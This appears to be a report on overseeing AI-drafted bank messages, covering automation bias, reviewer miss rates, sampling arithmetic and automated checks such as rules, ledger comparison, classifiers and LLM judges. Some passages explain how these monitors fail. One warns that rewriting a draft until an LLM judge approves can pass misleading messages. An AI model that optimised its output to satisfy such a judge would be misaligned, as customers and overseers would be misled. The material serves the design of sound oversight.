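Dangerous errors in AI drafts may not be very rare. In one simulation that Hu and colleagues describe, cancer doctors judged that about 7% of GPT-4's drafts risked severe harm or death. If reviewers caught 35% of those, about 4.6% of all messages would still go out with a dangerous error. This figure is an illustration, not any hospital's actual error rate, because it combines two different experiments and newer models probably make fewer such errors.

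### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. A person makes an error of commission by following a wrong suggestion despite contrary information, as when a reviewer approves the £25 minimum payment with the correct figure open on her screen. An error of omission is a failure to notice a problem because the software did not flag it, as when the monitoring software raises no alarm and the reviewer overlooks a missing interest rate.

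Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured how much incorrect suggestions mislead experts. They asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to standard categories of cancer risk, using suggestions supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
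|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82% | 46% |

Experience gave some protection, but even the very experienced radiologists usually erred when the suggestion was wrong. They could see the whole image, so missing information doesn't explain their errors. Banks need to show reviewers the account record, but this alone may not solve the problem.

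The experiment compares correct AI suggestions with incorrect ones, so it can't show how the same radiologists would have read those 12 images without AI. Only five of the radiologists were very experienced. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) notes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large the effects are.

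People can also underuse a machine's answers. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Many of the doctors evidently didn't adopt its better answers. Similarly, a reviewer at a bank might change a sentence that was right and introduce an error. The bank won't notice such errors if it counts every change as a success.

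Fluent writing may make automation bias worse. *AI drafts for patient portal replies may increase primary care clinician editing* quotes Sarah Preum, a co-author of a 2026 analysis of more than 146,000 patient conversations, who found that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one". Clumsy sentences in a colleague's careless letter often prompt the reader to check the facts too. A language model writes equally smoothly whether its figures are right or wrong, so the reader loses that cue. This explanation is plausible, but neither the simulation with doctors nor the mammogram experiment tested it.

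### Why rare faults are easier to miss

Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of errors as drafts improve and errors become rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to airport luggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did, because they had learned to expect nothing and gave up the search sooner.

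The consequences for a bank are easiest to see by applying these miss rates to 10,000 messages:

| Share of messages with a fault | Share of faults missed | Faulty messages | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 5,000 | 4,650 | 350 |
| 10% | 16% | 1,000 | 840 | 160 |
| 1% | 30% | 100 | 70 | 30 |

Better drafts still protect customers because fewer faulty messages go out. But a tenfold drop in the fault rate, from 10% to 1%, reduces missed faults only about fivefold. The reviewer reads as many messages as before but catches 70 faults instead of 840.

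Reading an email differs from searching a picture, so a bank shouldn't assume the same rates, but its reviewers will probably also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Medical Economics reports that Biro and colleagues suggest the doctors in their study became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. Their experiment can't confirm this explanation because they didn't vary the share of faulty drafts. If they are right, doctors might do even worse in daily work than in the simulation, where more than a fifth of the drafts had an error.

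Haste may explain some of these misses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people take back their last answer and found that the tendency to miss rare targets almost disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) also allowed corrections but used more realistic images of luggage, and people still missed many of the rare targets. Holding each approved email for a minute so that the reviewer can recall it would be a simple precaution, but it would only help with errors the reviewer notices just after approving the message.

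The effect also makes it harder to measure how well reviewers catch errors. If a bank tests its reviewers by planting errors in one message in five, they will probably catch a larger share of errors than they do on an ordinary day.

### Errors that people can check, and errors they must judge

Whether people catch an error depends heavily on whether they can compare it with something. *Credit where credit is due*, an FCA research note (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons et al., 2025), reports a test of this with 8,860 UK adults, who were consumers, not trained reviewers. Each saw five invented credit applications, each with an algorithm's decision and an explanation of it, and chose whether to accept or challenge each decision. They knew the algorithm could be wrong, and they earned money for correct answers.

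Three of the five decisions were wrong, each for a different reason:

- **Wrong data.** The algorithm counted a debt collection account against the applicant, but the applicant's profile showed none.
- **Too much weight on one fact.** The algorithm rejected an applicant because of past debt collection and ignored an income of £180,000.
- **A relevant fact left out.** The algorithm rejected another applicant without considering an income of £280,000.

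Belton and colleagues also varied the explanation. The control group saw a list of the available data with its sources and typical values. The other groups saw which facts the algorithm used and how much each mattered, either alone, with the control group's list, or with both the list and the exact decision rule.

| | List of data (control) | Facts used and their weight | Combination | Combination and rule |
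|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the wrong data | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Challenged the excessive weight | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the omission | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Correct across all five cases | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Confident they could challenge an error | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

When the screen showed the contradiction, untrained people caught more than 90% of errors. They also rarely raised false alarms. The control group accepted the two correct decisions 96% and 94% of the time. People caught a smaller share of errors when the data and calculation were correct but the algorithm's reasoning was wrong.

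Martin's credit-limit email contains this second type of problem. Its figures match his account, so a reviewer who compares them will find no contradiction. To stop the email, she has to question the decision to offer him more credit. The experiment suggests that people find this much harder, though trained lending staff might do better than the public.

Fuller explanations made the participants more confident and less accurate. Belton and colleagues offer two possible reasons. More information may hide the error, or people who see the decision rule may check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the rule is sensible. A bank could cause the same problem by giving reviewers a checklist that covers only whether a draft follows the approved prompt. Banks should test review aids by counting the errors reviewers catch, because asking reviewers whether they feel well informed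 would have favoured the fuller explanations here.

The experiment's conditions were favorable to participants in at least one respect, because 60% of the decisions were wrong. A bank reviewer sees far fewer errors and often has little time. Someone with ten seconds per email can read the text but can't check it against the account record. People are good at that comparison, but time pressure tends to prevent it, as it did for the bank staff who signed foreclosure papers.

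### Does a banker improve the advice, or only the customer's trust in it?

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested bank staff, but on investment advice instead of written messages. The researchers worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in other people's personal loans. An AI model estimated the risk that each borrower would default.

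Twenty-seven experienced bankers each assessed ten loans. They first judged the risk and recommended whether to invest, then saw the AI's risk rating and gave their final answers. To motivate them, the researchers paid €10 for each correct recommendation among two chosen at random. The bankers' final recommendations agreed with the AI's in 70% of cases. Overall, the bankers were about 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

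The study had only 27 bankers and 24 loans, so it could have missed a modest benefit or harm. The bankers also had little chance to add anything, because they saw the same seven facts about each loan as the AI. They couldn't phone the borrower or look at recent account activity, just as the lawyer at Pressler & Pressler could check complaints only against the client's spreadsheet.

The researchers then offered the advice to customers who visited the bank's branches and analysed the choices of 130 of them. Each customer had €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans. On the four loans where the AI and the bankers gave the same advice, customers followed it 79.2% of the time if they knew that a banker had worked with the AI, and 68.3% of the time if they believed it came from the AI alone.

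Customers were about as likely to follow the advice when the researchers presented it as a banker's own work. So they probably weren't reasoning that a banker and an AI together make fewer mistakes. A follow-up online experiment suggested that they followed the advice out of emotional trust, meaning they felt comfortable because a person was involved.

These customers earned more by following the advice because it was right for seven of the ten loans. But their trust did not depend on how good the advice was. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that giving a person the final say can make people more willing to follow AI advice "for better or worse". If the same proportions held for bad advice, about 11 more customers in every 100 would follow it if it carried a banker's name.

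A bank that advertises its human review risks making customers more likely to trust errors the reviewer missed. For example, a collections email that says "checked by Sarah in our support team" may persuade more customers to pay, including customers whose balance is wrong if Sarah checked only the tone.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a US scholar of technology policy, examined 41 such policies and concluded from research on human judgement that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. He argues that the policies can therefore do harm, because they create a false sense of security, make it acceptable for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, and shift responsibility from the people who chose and built the system to the employee assigned to oversee it.

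Suppose a lender discovers that its language model sometimes invents the terms of a payment plan. The compliance department would normally block the system, but approves it because an employee will read every draft. If the employee catches a third of the invented terms, customers receive the other two-thirds. Those customers would have been better off if the lender had never proposed the review, because the compliance department would have blocked the launch.

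Green's conclusion depends on whether the lender would have launched the system even without a reviewer. If so, a reviewer who catches a third of the errors is an improvement. Green was also writing about government decisions, such as those on benefits and bail, which people can't avoid and which can change their lives. Many marketing emails carry smaller risks, but his argument fits debt collection fairly well because customers in arrears can't easily take their debt elsewhere.

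*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) describes a related criticism from the legal literature. A firm may escape the restrictions on fully automated decisions by adding a person, even if that person merely approves the result. Some firms may include the person mainly so that someone can take the blame. The EU court's *SCHUFA* judgment makes it harder to avoid the restrictions this way for credit decisions, but it doesn't apply to most messages.

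Instead of the usual requirement, Green would make an agency justify using the algorithm at all and give evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review both before the agency could proceed. Public approval makes little sense for a bank's email software, but the demand for evidence is easy to apply to a bank, which can measure its reviewers' detection rate before it relies on them.

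### When people do catch errors

Human review can work, despite poor results in experiments. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of almost 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, in which two radiologists read each image. AI support also reduced their reading by 44%.

This is consistent with the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, because AI can mislead radiologists when its suggestions are wrong and still improve their results overall if its suggestions are usually right. The radiologists in the trial were looking for something very rare, but they had the image, the training to read it and the authority to call a patient back. Few reviewers of bank messages work in equally good conditions.

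Züger and colleagues studied the role of such conditions in German consumer lending through a discussion with 13 experts and interviews with 19. Automated systems there recommend whether to grant a loan, using a green, yellow or red light. A yellow light sends the application to a risk analyst, who can decide largely independently of the system. One adviser described a customer who had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. The system registered no income and would have rejected him, but the adviser knew the payment would easily last until his pension began.

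The adviser could correct the system because he knew a fact that it lacked and his bank allowed exceptions. Züger and colleagues find that several things influence whether staff use that freedom, including how well they understand the system and whether they fear punishment for a wrong decision. Employees who get into trouble only when they depart from the recommendation will learn to follow it. This evidence comes from interviews with experts who had reason to value their own judgement. The interviews include no count of errors caught, and the systems used fixed rules rather than language models. One adviser recalled colleagues who turned down a sound business customer because another company in the same industry had once defaulted.

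### Remedies that researchers have tested

Training has a mixed record. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice from a language model still misled doctors who had received AI training. Such a trial can't show whether the training helped without a comparable group of untrained doctors. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) tested training more directly in a flight simulation. Participants who were taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions from the computer, but they still overlooked problems it had not reported. Similar training at a bank might help reviewers catch false statements more than missing disclosures.

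In that experiment, teams of two made as many of these errors as people working alone. A bank that has two employees approve each draft may therefore get less protection than it expects, especially if each assumes that the other has checked the figures.

Making participants accountable worked better in another flight simulation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some of them that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and these participants showed less automation bias. A bank could ask its reviewers to explain a few randomly chosen approvals each week, but this would probably fail if the bank judged them mainly on speed.

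Another approach is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice or request it. They followed wrong advice less often than those who immediately received the advice with an explanation, but they still sometimes followed it. Participants liked the most effective designs least.

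A message reviewer could work in a similar way. Before showing her the draft, the software could show her the account record and prompt her to state what the customer owes and whether anything should stop the message. She would then compare the draft with her own answers. In Dana's case, the reviewer would find the unresolved dispute before reading a polite request for payment that could make the account look normal. This design still needs to be tested with bank staff.

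Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short practice sessions helped people spot rare targets in pictures. During practice, targets were common and people learned after each answer whether they were right. When they returned to pictures with few targets, they missed fewer of them. Reviewers could prepare for rare faults in a similar way by beginning a shift with 20 drafts that contain many known faults. This would also remind them what a wrong balance or an improper threat looks like.

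An employee who never writes replies to customers in arrears may also gradually forget the rules she needs to check one. Sánchez reports that after doctors began routinely using AI during colonoscopies, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations done without it, down from 28.4% before. This comes from one before-and-after study, so something else may have caused the decline.

Most of these remedies take time. A reviewer who opens the record, forms her own view and then reads the draft does much of the work that the language model was meant to save. Even without these steps, the time savings are uncertain. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a gain of about 20 seconds per reply at one US health system, which reviewing and editing might cancel out.

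## How many messages people can check

A proper check takes time, and reading every message in a bulk operation takes more of it than most banks would pay for. The arithmetic below follows one invented bank and rests on five assumptions:

- The bank sends 1,000,000 AI-written messages a month.
- 0.2% of them, or 2,000, are faulty.
- A reviewer catches 60% of the faults in the messages she reads.
- She spends one minute on each message.
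- A full-time reviewer reads for 140 hours a month.

The 60% is optimistic, since at least 65% of the doctors who checked AI-drafted replies missed each planted error. One minute is too short to study a customer's account, though it is more than the lawyer at Pressler & Pressler spent on the average lawsuit.

### Reading everything, or reading a share

If the bank holds messages back until the reviewers have finished, and picks the ones they read at random, the results are as follows:

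| Share read | Messages read | Hours a month | Full-time staff | Faulty messages stopped | Faulty messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 16,667 | 119 | 1,200 | 800 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 1,667 | 12 | 120 | 1,880 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 833 | 6 | 60 | 1,940 |
| 2% | 20,000 | 333 | 2.4 | 24 | 1,976 |
| 0.26% | 2,600 | 43 | 0.3 | 3 | 1,997 |

With 119 people reading all month, 800 faulty messages still reach customers. A second team of 119 could cut that to 320, but only if the two teams missed messages independently of each other. The flight simulations give little reason to expect this, since pairs made as many errors as individuals.

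The 2% sample contains about 40 faulty messages, and reviewers stop 24 of them. With random sampling, the share of all faulty messages that reviewers stop is the share of messages they read multiplied by the detection rate, here 2% × 60%, or 1.2%. Reviewers read for about 14 hours to stop one faulty message, and this time is the same at every share in the table.

False alarms add to the work. If reviewers wrongly flag 1% of sound messages, reading every message produces 9,980 false alarms along with the 1,200 real catches, and someone has to check every flagged message again.

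The result depends most on the assumption that each review takes one minute. At three minutes per message, enough to open the account record, the bank would need 357 reviewers. Some checks take far longer. The 58 US debt collectors surveyed for a 2016 CFPB study most often said that resolving a disputed debt takes 15 to 30 minutes of staff time. That includes getting documents from the creditor and sending them to the customer, so it is more than a review of one message, but it gives an idea of the work needed to check whether a balance is right.

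### What a sample is good for

A sample review that stops 1.2% of faults is a poor safeguard, but the bank can still use it to estimate how many faults its system produces and to spot new ones.

To estimate the fault rate, the bank divides the number of faults caught by the number of messages read, then by the detection rate. With 24 catches in 20,000 messages and a detection rate of 60%, the estimate is 0.12% ÷ 0.6, or 0.2%. The number of catches varies by chance, mostly between about 15 and 34 a month, so the estimate could range from 0.13% to 0.28%. This is precise enough to show a doubling of the fault rate, which would raise the expected catches to 48.

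The precision of the estimated fault rate depends on how many messages reviewers read, and hardly at all on what share of the total that is. A bank that sent ten million messages would get an almost equally precise estimate from reading 20,000. The share of faults that reviewers catch matters more. If they actually catch 30%, the 24 faults they found in 20,000 messages imply a fault rate of 0.4%.

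The sample also has to be random, and the list it comes from has to be complete. Select Statistics' *Using Statistical Sampling for Monitoring Call Centre Quality* warns that choosing only calls made during office hours can bias the result, because the people who phone then may differ from other customers. According to FINRA (2024), TD Private Client Wealth often failed to add new employees' email accounts to its review queue, which left about 3.5 million emails from 691 accounts unreviewed. Sampling a larger share of the queue would not have reached them. A bank could make the same mistake by launching a chatbot without connecting it to the review software.

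Noticing a new fault is a matter of probability. Let *p* be the share of messages that contain this particular fault, *s* the detection rate for it, and *n* the number of messages read. (The earlier letters *f* and *d* covered all faults together.) The chance that any one message in the sample contains the fault and the reviewer catches it is *ps*. The chance that this happens at least once in the whole sample is therefore:

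1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*

Suppose a new fault appears in 1 message in 10,000, so 100 customers a month receive it. With *s* at 60% and *n* at 20,000, the bank has about a 70% chance of catching it at least once in a month, and about 91% over two months. If the fault appears in 1 message in 1,000, the bank is almost certain to catch it within a month. If it appears in 1 in 100,000, the chance of catching it in a month is 11%.

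If the same error appears in messages to a hundred customers, a reviewer who corrects one message and moves on to the next draft protects only one of them. To protect the others, someone has to recognise that the error is part of a pattern. The reviewer needs to record it, and the bank then has to search its other messages for it.

### When reviewers find nothing

A clean sample is weaker evidence of a low fault rate than it looks. By the rule of three, if a check of *n* messages finds no faults, the 95% upper limit on the fault rate is about 3/*n*. This limit is the fault rate *p* at which a sample would have only a 5% chance of being clean. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives roughly 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

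If reviewers check 3,000 messages and find no faults, the upper limit on the fault rate is about 0.1%, or 1,000 faulty messages a month at the invented bank. This assumes that reviewers catch every fault. If they catch 60%, checking 3,000 messages is equivalent to checking 1,800 perfectly, and the limit rises to about 0.17%. If they catch 35%, roughly the best rate that the doctors achieved on any one error, the limit is nearly 0.3%.

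The rule matters most before a launch, when a bank has few messages to read. If reviewers catch 60% of faults and find none in 300 trial drafts, the fault rate could still be 1.7%, or about 17,000 faulty messages a month.

### How much firms actually check

Published figures on the share of messages reviewed mostly cover phone calls and brokers' emails. According to McKinsey's *AI mastery in customer care*, contact centres manually check the quality of less than 5% of conversations. CPA Practice Advisor mentions review rates of 5% to 10% when brokers supervise communications, and explains that sampling became accepted because nobody could plausibly read everything.

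For *The 2026 UK Contact Centre Conduct Risk Report* (2026), MaxContact surveyed 285 managers at contact centres regulated by the FCA. It found that 54% had discovered a compliance breach or harm to a customer outside their routine sample, though almost 86% were confident that they could show the FCA evidence of fair treatment. MaxContact says people assess an average of 5% of calls a week. The company sells automated checks, so it has an interest in making samples look inadequate. The 54% is also weak evidence of poor reviewing, because a centre that checks 5% of calls at random will miss about 95% of its breaches however well its staff listen.

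US brokers have no fixed share to meet. The passage of FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007) that BrokeAndBroker's *Sonny Corleone At the Toll Booth* (2019) quotes rules out any prescribed minimum and asks for an amount that is reasonable given the firm's size, business, customers and staff. FINRA has since found some amounts unreasonable:

- Wilson-Davis, a broker with about 36 representatives, read 100 random emails every other week in 2013. In the weeks between, it read emails that contained any of 24 search terms. FINRA fined it $32,500.
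- Another broker read 0.26% of its emails over four years, according to Vigilant's *Failure of Properly Implementing WSPs* (2024), and paid $45,000. One of its search terms was the firm's own name, which appeared in almost every email. The fine and the period match FX News Group's *FINRA fines OFG Financial Services for deficient oversight of electronic communications*.

Bill Singer objects in BrokeAndBroker that FINRA told Wilson-Davis its sample was too small without saying what size would have been enough. If 1 email in 1,000 had contained a certain fault, and the reviewer had a 60% chance of recognising it, each sample of 100 would have had about a 6% chance of revealing it, which supports FINRA's criticism. But Singer is right that a firm can't calculate a sufficient sample size from the word "reasonable".

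A bank can decide how many messages to review by choosing the rarest fault it wants to notice within a month. For a 95% chance of noticing it, reviewers need to read about 3/(*ps*) messages that month, where *p* is the share of messages with the fault and *s* is the chance that a reviewer spots it when reading one of them. For a fault that occurs in 1 message in 10,000 and that reviewers spot 60% of the time, that is 50,000 messages, or a month's work for six full-time reviewers.

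A firm also has to keep enough staff to read messages as volumes grow. In 2017, FINRA fined Raymond James, another US broker, $2 million. According to FINRA, the firm's software flagged suspicious emails, but the firm assigned too few people to read them.

### One change, thousands of errors

The formulas assume that errors occur independently and at a steady rate. This is a fair assumption for employees who make occasional slips, but a language model uses the same prompt for a whole campaign, so a mistake in the prompt can affect every message.

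Ordinary software has already produced errors on this scale. One missing code in an order system at Wells Fargo Securities led the firm to send about 2.27 million trade confirmations without a required statement that the prices were averages (FINRA, 2024). The customers were institutions that could look up the individual prices online, so the harm was probably small. The firm discovered the error by chance during an unrelated review, then kept sending incomplete confirmations for about another ten months.

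Suppose the invented bank's supplier updates the language model one morning, and a tenth of the messages lose the sentence that tells customers where to get help with debt. The bank sends about 33,000 messages a day, so about 3,300 would be faulty that day. A 2% sample would contain about 67 of these, and reviewers would almost certainly notice. But if they read the sample a week later, more than 23,000 customers would already have received an incomplete message.

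For a fault this common, checking a small sample right after any change is better than checking a large one later. If the bank reads the first 50 messages before releasing the rest, it has about a 95% chance of catching the fault, and the reading takes less than an hour. Last month's clean results can't replace this check because they came from the old version of the model.

Repeated errors also make the detection rate less reliable, because a reviewer who sees the same fault in a thousand messages may recognise it every time or never. The formula instead assumes a separate 60% chance of catching each faulty message. If 60% means that reviewers can recognise six in ten kinds of fault, their chance of catching a new kind never rises above 60%, however many messages they read.

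Wells Fargo's written procedures did not at first include a check for the missing statement, so its reviewers could have read thousands of confirmations without flagging the omission. FINRA (2024) found that the broker LPL had sent customers letters that misstated the fees for switching investments, because the database behind the letters lacked some charges and the firm used the wrong transactions for others. A reviewer who checked such a letter against the same database could have found no error.

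### Faults that affect only a few customers

Some faults affect only a small group of messages. Rockefeller Financial, a US broker, left required price information off certain confirmations, and FINRA traced the failure to the coding of orders that the firm's representatives placed by phone. The representatives placed most orders online, so a random sample of the firm's orders would have contained mainly unaffected ones.

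At the invented bank, suppose 200 of the month's messages go to customers in a breathing space from debt enforcement, and 40 of them wrongly demand payment. A random 2% sample would include about four of the 200 messages. Reviewers would have a 38% chance of catching at least one of the 40 wrong ones.

Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the messages into groups and drawing a random sample from each, so the sample includes every group. If the bank reads 50 of the 200 breathing-space messages, which takes 50 minutes, the chance of catching the fault rises above 99%.

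In risk-based sampling, reviewers read a larger share of messages where faults are more likely or would do more harm. The FINRA notice allows firms to set different shares for different branches and individuals, and suggests reading more of the emails of an employee with a disciplinary record. For AI-written messages, the nearest equivalents to such an employee are probably a new prompt, a recently updated model and any system that has produced faults before.

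The table below spreads the same 2,000 faults unevenly across four groups, again as an assumption, and compares two ways of reading 20,000 messages.

| Group | Messages | Faulty | Random 2%: read | Random 2%: stopped | Risk-based: read | Risk-based: stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collections, customer known to be vulnerable or in difficulty | 10,000 | 500 | 200 | 6 | 10,000 | 300 |
| Other collections | 190,000 | 760 | 3,800 | 9 | 6,000 | 14 |
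| Marketing and cross-selling | 300,000 | 600 | 6,000 | 7 | 3,000 | 4 |
| Routine service messages | 500,000 | 140 | 10,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 24 | 20,000 | 318 |

For the same reading time, the risk-based plan stops 13 times as many faulty messages and protects the customers whom a bad message would hurt most. This gain depends on the bank guessing correctly where the faults are and on the account notes being complete. A customer who has told nobody about her illness, for example, will be put in the wrong group.

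The risk-based plan is less likely to catch new faults in routine messages. If a new fault appears in 1 routine message in 1,000, reaching 500 customers, the random sample would almost certainly reveal it within a month. Under the risk-based plan, reviewers read only a tenth as many routine messages and have a 45% chance of finding it in that time. The bank should therefore keep checking some randomly chosen messages from every group, including those it considers safe.

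The bank also has to calculate the overall fault rate differently. Under the risk-based plan, reviewers catch faults in 1.6% of the messages they read, eight times the bank's true fault rate, because most of those messages come from the worst group. To correct for this, the bank estimates each group's fault rate, multiplies it by that group's share of all messages, and adds up the results.

Reviewers should spend more than a minute on each message to a customer in difficulty, because they need to check the account and the notes to find the likely faults. At five minutes for each of these messages and one minute for each of the others, the risk-based plan takes 1,000 hours a month, or about seven full-time reviewers. A bank that sends a million messages a month could plausibly employ that many. But unless the extra time raises the detection rate above 60%, they would still miss 200 of the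 500 faulty messages in the group they read in full.

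## How automated monitoring of messages works, and how accurate it is

Software can check every message a bank sends, including the ones its reviewers have no time to read. Automated monitoring usually combines several checks, because different faults have to be detected in different ways. The most dependable checks compare a message with a record. Language models can also judge wording, but they raise many false alarms and tend to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the message.

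### A message with one wrong fee

Consider an invented email that a UK bank's language model drafts for a credit card customer:

> Hi Priya, your last payment reached us three days late, so we've added a late fee of £21. Your balance is now £612. If money is tight at the moment, please call us and we'll go through your options.

The bank actually charged her £12. Everything else in the email is correct, and the system will send it on a Tuesday at 10:15 a.m. Before that, four checks examine it, each suited to different kinds of fault:

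| Kind of fault | Fixed rules | Figures against the record | Trained classifier | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | Known false phrases only | Yes, for amounts, rates and dates | Seldom | Only if its prompt includes the facts |
| Missing disclosure | Yes, if the wording is standard | No | Sometimes | Usually, even if the wording varies |
| Unfair pressure or tone | Banned phrases only | No | If it resembles past breaches | Often |
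| Wrong recipient or time | Yes, if the data is current | No | No | Only with the contact data |
| Mismatch between words and action | Only if a rule covers that action | Sometimes, if the action changes a figure | No | Only with the action log |

### Fixed rules

Fixed rules are yes-or-no conditions that a program can check, such as whether it is after 9 p.m. where the customer lives, whether she has opted out, and whether the text contains a banned phrase or lacks a required disclosure. They cost little to run, give consistent results, and can catch messages with the wrong send time or recipient, but Priya's email passes all of them.

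Rules about wording are weaker, because they cover only the phrases someone thought to list. A ban on "legal action" would miss "our solicitors will take it from here" and block "we won't take legal action". *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports that one pattern-based guardrail caught 69% of violations, and that 73% of its blocks were justified. The test set was deliberately difficult, so these rates don't describe performance on ordinary traffic.

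Rules also miss permissions that people give in free text. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) analyses 22 test runs with false alarms. In 15 of them, the user had authorised the recipient in free text, but the check used only a list of permitted recipients. A bank would have the same problem if a customer who works nights asked in a chat for late messages and nobody updated her contact hours.

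Many duties are hard to express as rules. Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026), in *Following the Flow the Law Requires*, describe a Thai debt-collection voice agent that their company developed. A typical procedure for it contained 35 constraints, and software could check only eight. They therefore limited the agent to a catalogue of approved sentences, 57 in that procedure, so it cannot invent a threat. It can still use one at the wrong moment, for example by mentioning the debt before confirming who answered the phone. After training, the agent passed 40 of 43 test scenarios, up from 15.

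### Comparing figures with the account record

Software extracts each amount, rate and date from the draft, identifies what it refers to, and compares it with the corresponding entry. The email fails this check because the draft lists Priya's late fee as £21 and the ledger lists it as £12.

An automated check must identify what each figure in a message refers to. If Priya's minimum payment were £21, a check that only looked for "21" somewhere in her record would pass the email, even if the email used that number for something else.

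The comparison also depends on the ledger being correct. If the bank had charged £21 by mistake, the email would match the ledger and pass the check, even though the bank would owe Priya £9. Claims without figures, such as "this won't affect your credit file", need a different check.

A test outside banking suggests that automated fact-checkers can be reliable when they flag a claim as false. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026), people reviewed 200 claims that an automated checker had marked as refuted and agreed with 188 of those verdicts. This review doesn't show how many false claims the checker missed. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey of such systems, suggests giving the checking model a calculator for totals and other calculations instead of relying on its own arithmetic.

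### Classifiers trained on past breaches

A compliance classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to sort messages into compliant and non-compliant ones. It can catch a threat worded in a new way if the threat resembles those in its training data. But the sentence about a £21 late fee in Priya's email looks like thousands of true sentences about late fees, so the classifier passes the email.

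A bank may not have enough recorded breaches to train a classifier, and regulations describe breaches in general terms. *FinGuard* (2026) addresses this by deriving 11 categories and 35 subcategories of violation from regulatory documents, then generating examples of each. A classifier trained on generated examples may miss violations that don't resemble them.

Messages can contain violations even when a classifier flags few of them. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) analyses 1,091 errors made by a trained compliance classifier. Of these, 90.3% were missed violations and 9.7% were false alarms. The tasks involved websites such as shops and forums, so a classifier for bank messages could make a different mix of errors.

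### An LLM judge with the written policy

An LLM judge receives the draft, the bank's written policy and a question, such as whether the message puts unfair pressure on the customer. It returns a verdict, usually with a reason. It can detect a disclosure even when the wording is unfamiliar, and the bank can change the policy without training a new model.

When a rulebook is long, an automated system may first need to find the rules that apply. *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content* (2026) describes a system that does this for a marketing draft and then checks the draft against the rules it found. If the first stage misses a rule about fees, the second stage won't check the draft against it.

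Whether the LLM judge catches the error in Priya's fee depends on its prompt. If the prompt includes only a policy that fees must be accurate, the judge has nothing to check £21 against. If it also includes her ledger or a price list with the £12 fee, the judge will probably flag the error, though a simple comparison of the two figures would do the same with less computation.

Irrelevant details can also change a verdict. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) gives an example in which a language model reached opposite verdicts on two calls that differed only in the agent's name. A bank can test for this by changing the customer's name in a message and running the check again.

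*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends using LLM judges in finance as structured evaluators, "not a source of truth". It also favours scoring different qualities separately, because a system can do well on tone and badly on facts. Priya's email is an example of this.

### Send, block, rewrite or pass to a person

Priya's email fails the figure check and might pass the other three. That one failure should stop the email, because a good score for tone doesn't show that the fee is right. If the bank averaged the four results, three largely irrelevant passes could outweigh the only check that found the error.

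The software can correct this email by inserting £12 from the ledger and repeating the checks. Rewriting an unfair sentence is riskier, because if a language model keeps rewriting until the LLM judge approves, the process selects drafts that satisfy the judge, and some may still mislead customers. Blocking is better when the recipient is wrong or a dispute is open, because no wording would make the message acceptable. The software should pass a message to a person when the decision depends on judgement, such as whether a sentence sounds like a threat.

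Because a wrong fee in the prompt could affect the whole campaign, the software could also pause sending after, say, five similar failures.

In a live chat, the checks have to finish before the reply goes out. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports that at least nine in ten of its checks took less than 100 milliseconds at every load tested. Those tests capped the input at about 3,000 words (4,096 tokens), so a full policy and a long conversation might not both fit.

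### What the log should record

For each interaction, *Persona Guardrail* records the decision, the agent involved, the rule applied, the policy version, the processing time and the outcome. For Priya's email, the bank should also keep the original draft, the version it sent, and the ledger entry with the correct fee. The bank can then explain the correction if she complains, and search for other customers who received the wrong figure.

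*Persona Guardrail* explains that block rates help staff find cases to investigate, but measuring errors requires examples whose correct labels are known. If a log shows that 1% of messages were blocked, the share that were faulty could be higher or lower. The log also contains personal data, so the framework limits what content it keeps, how long it keeps it and who can see it.

### Vendor claims and a test of general-purpose guardrails

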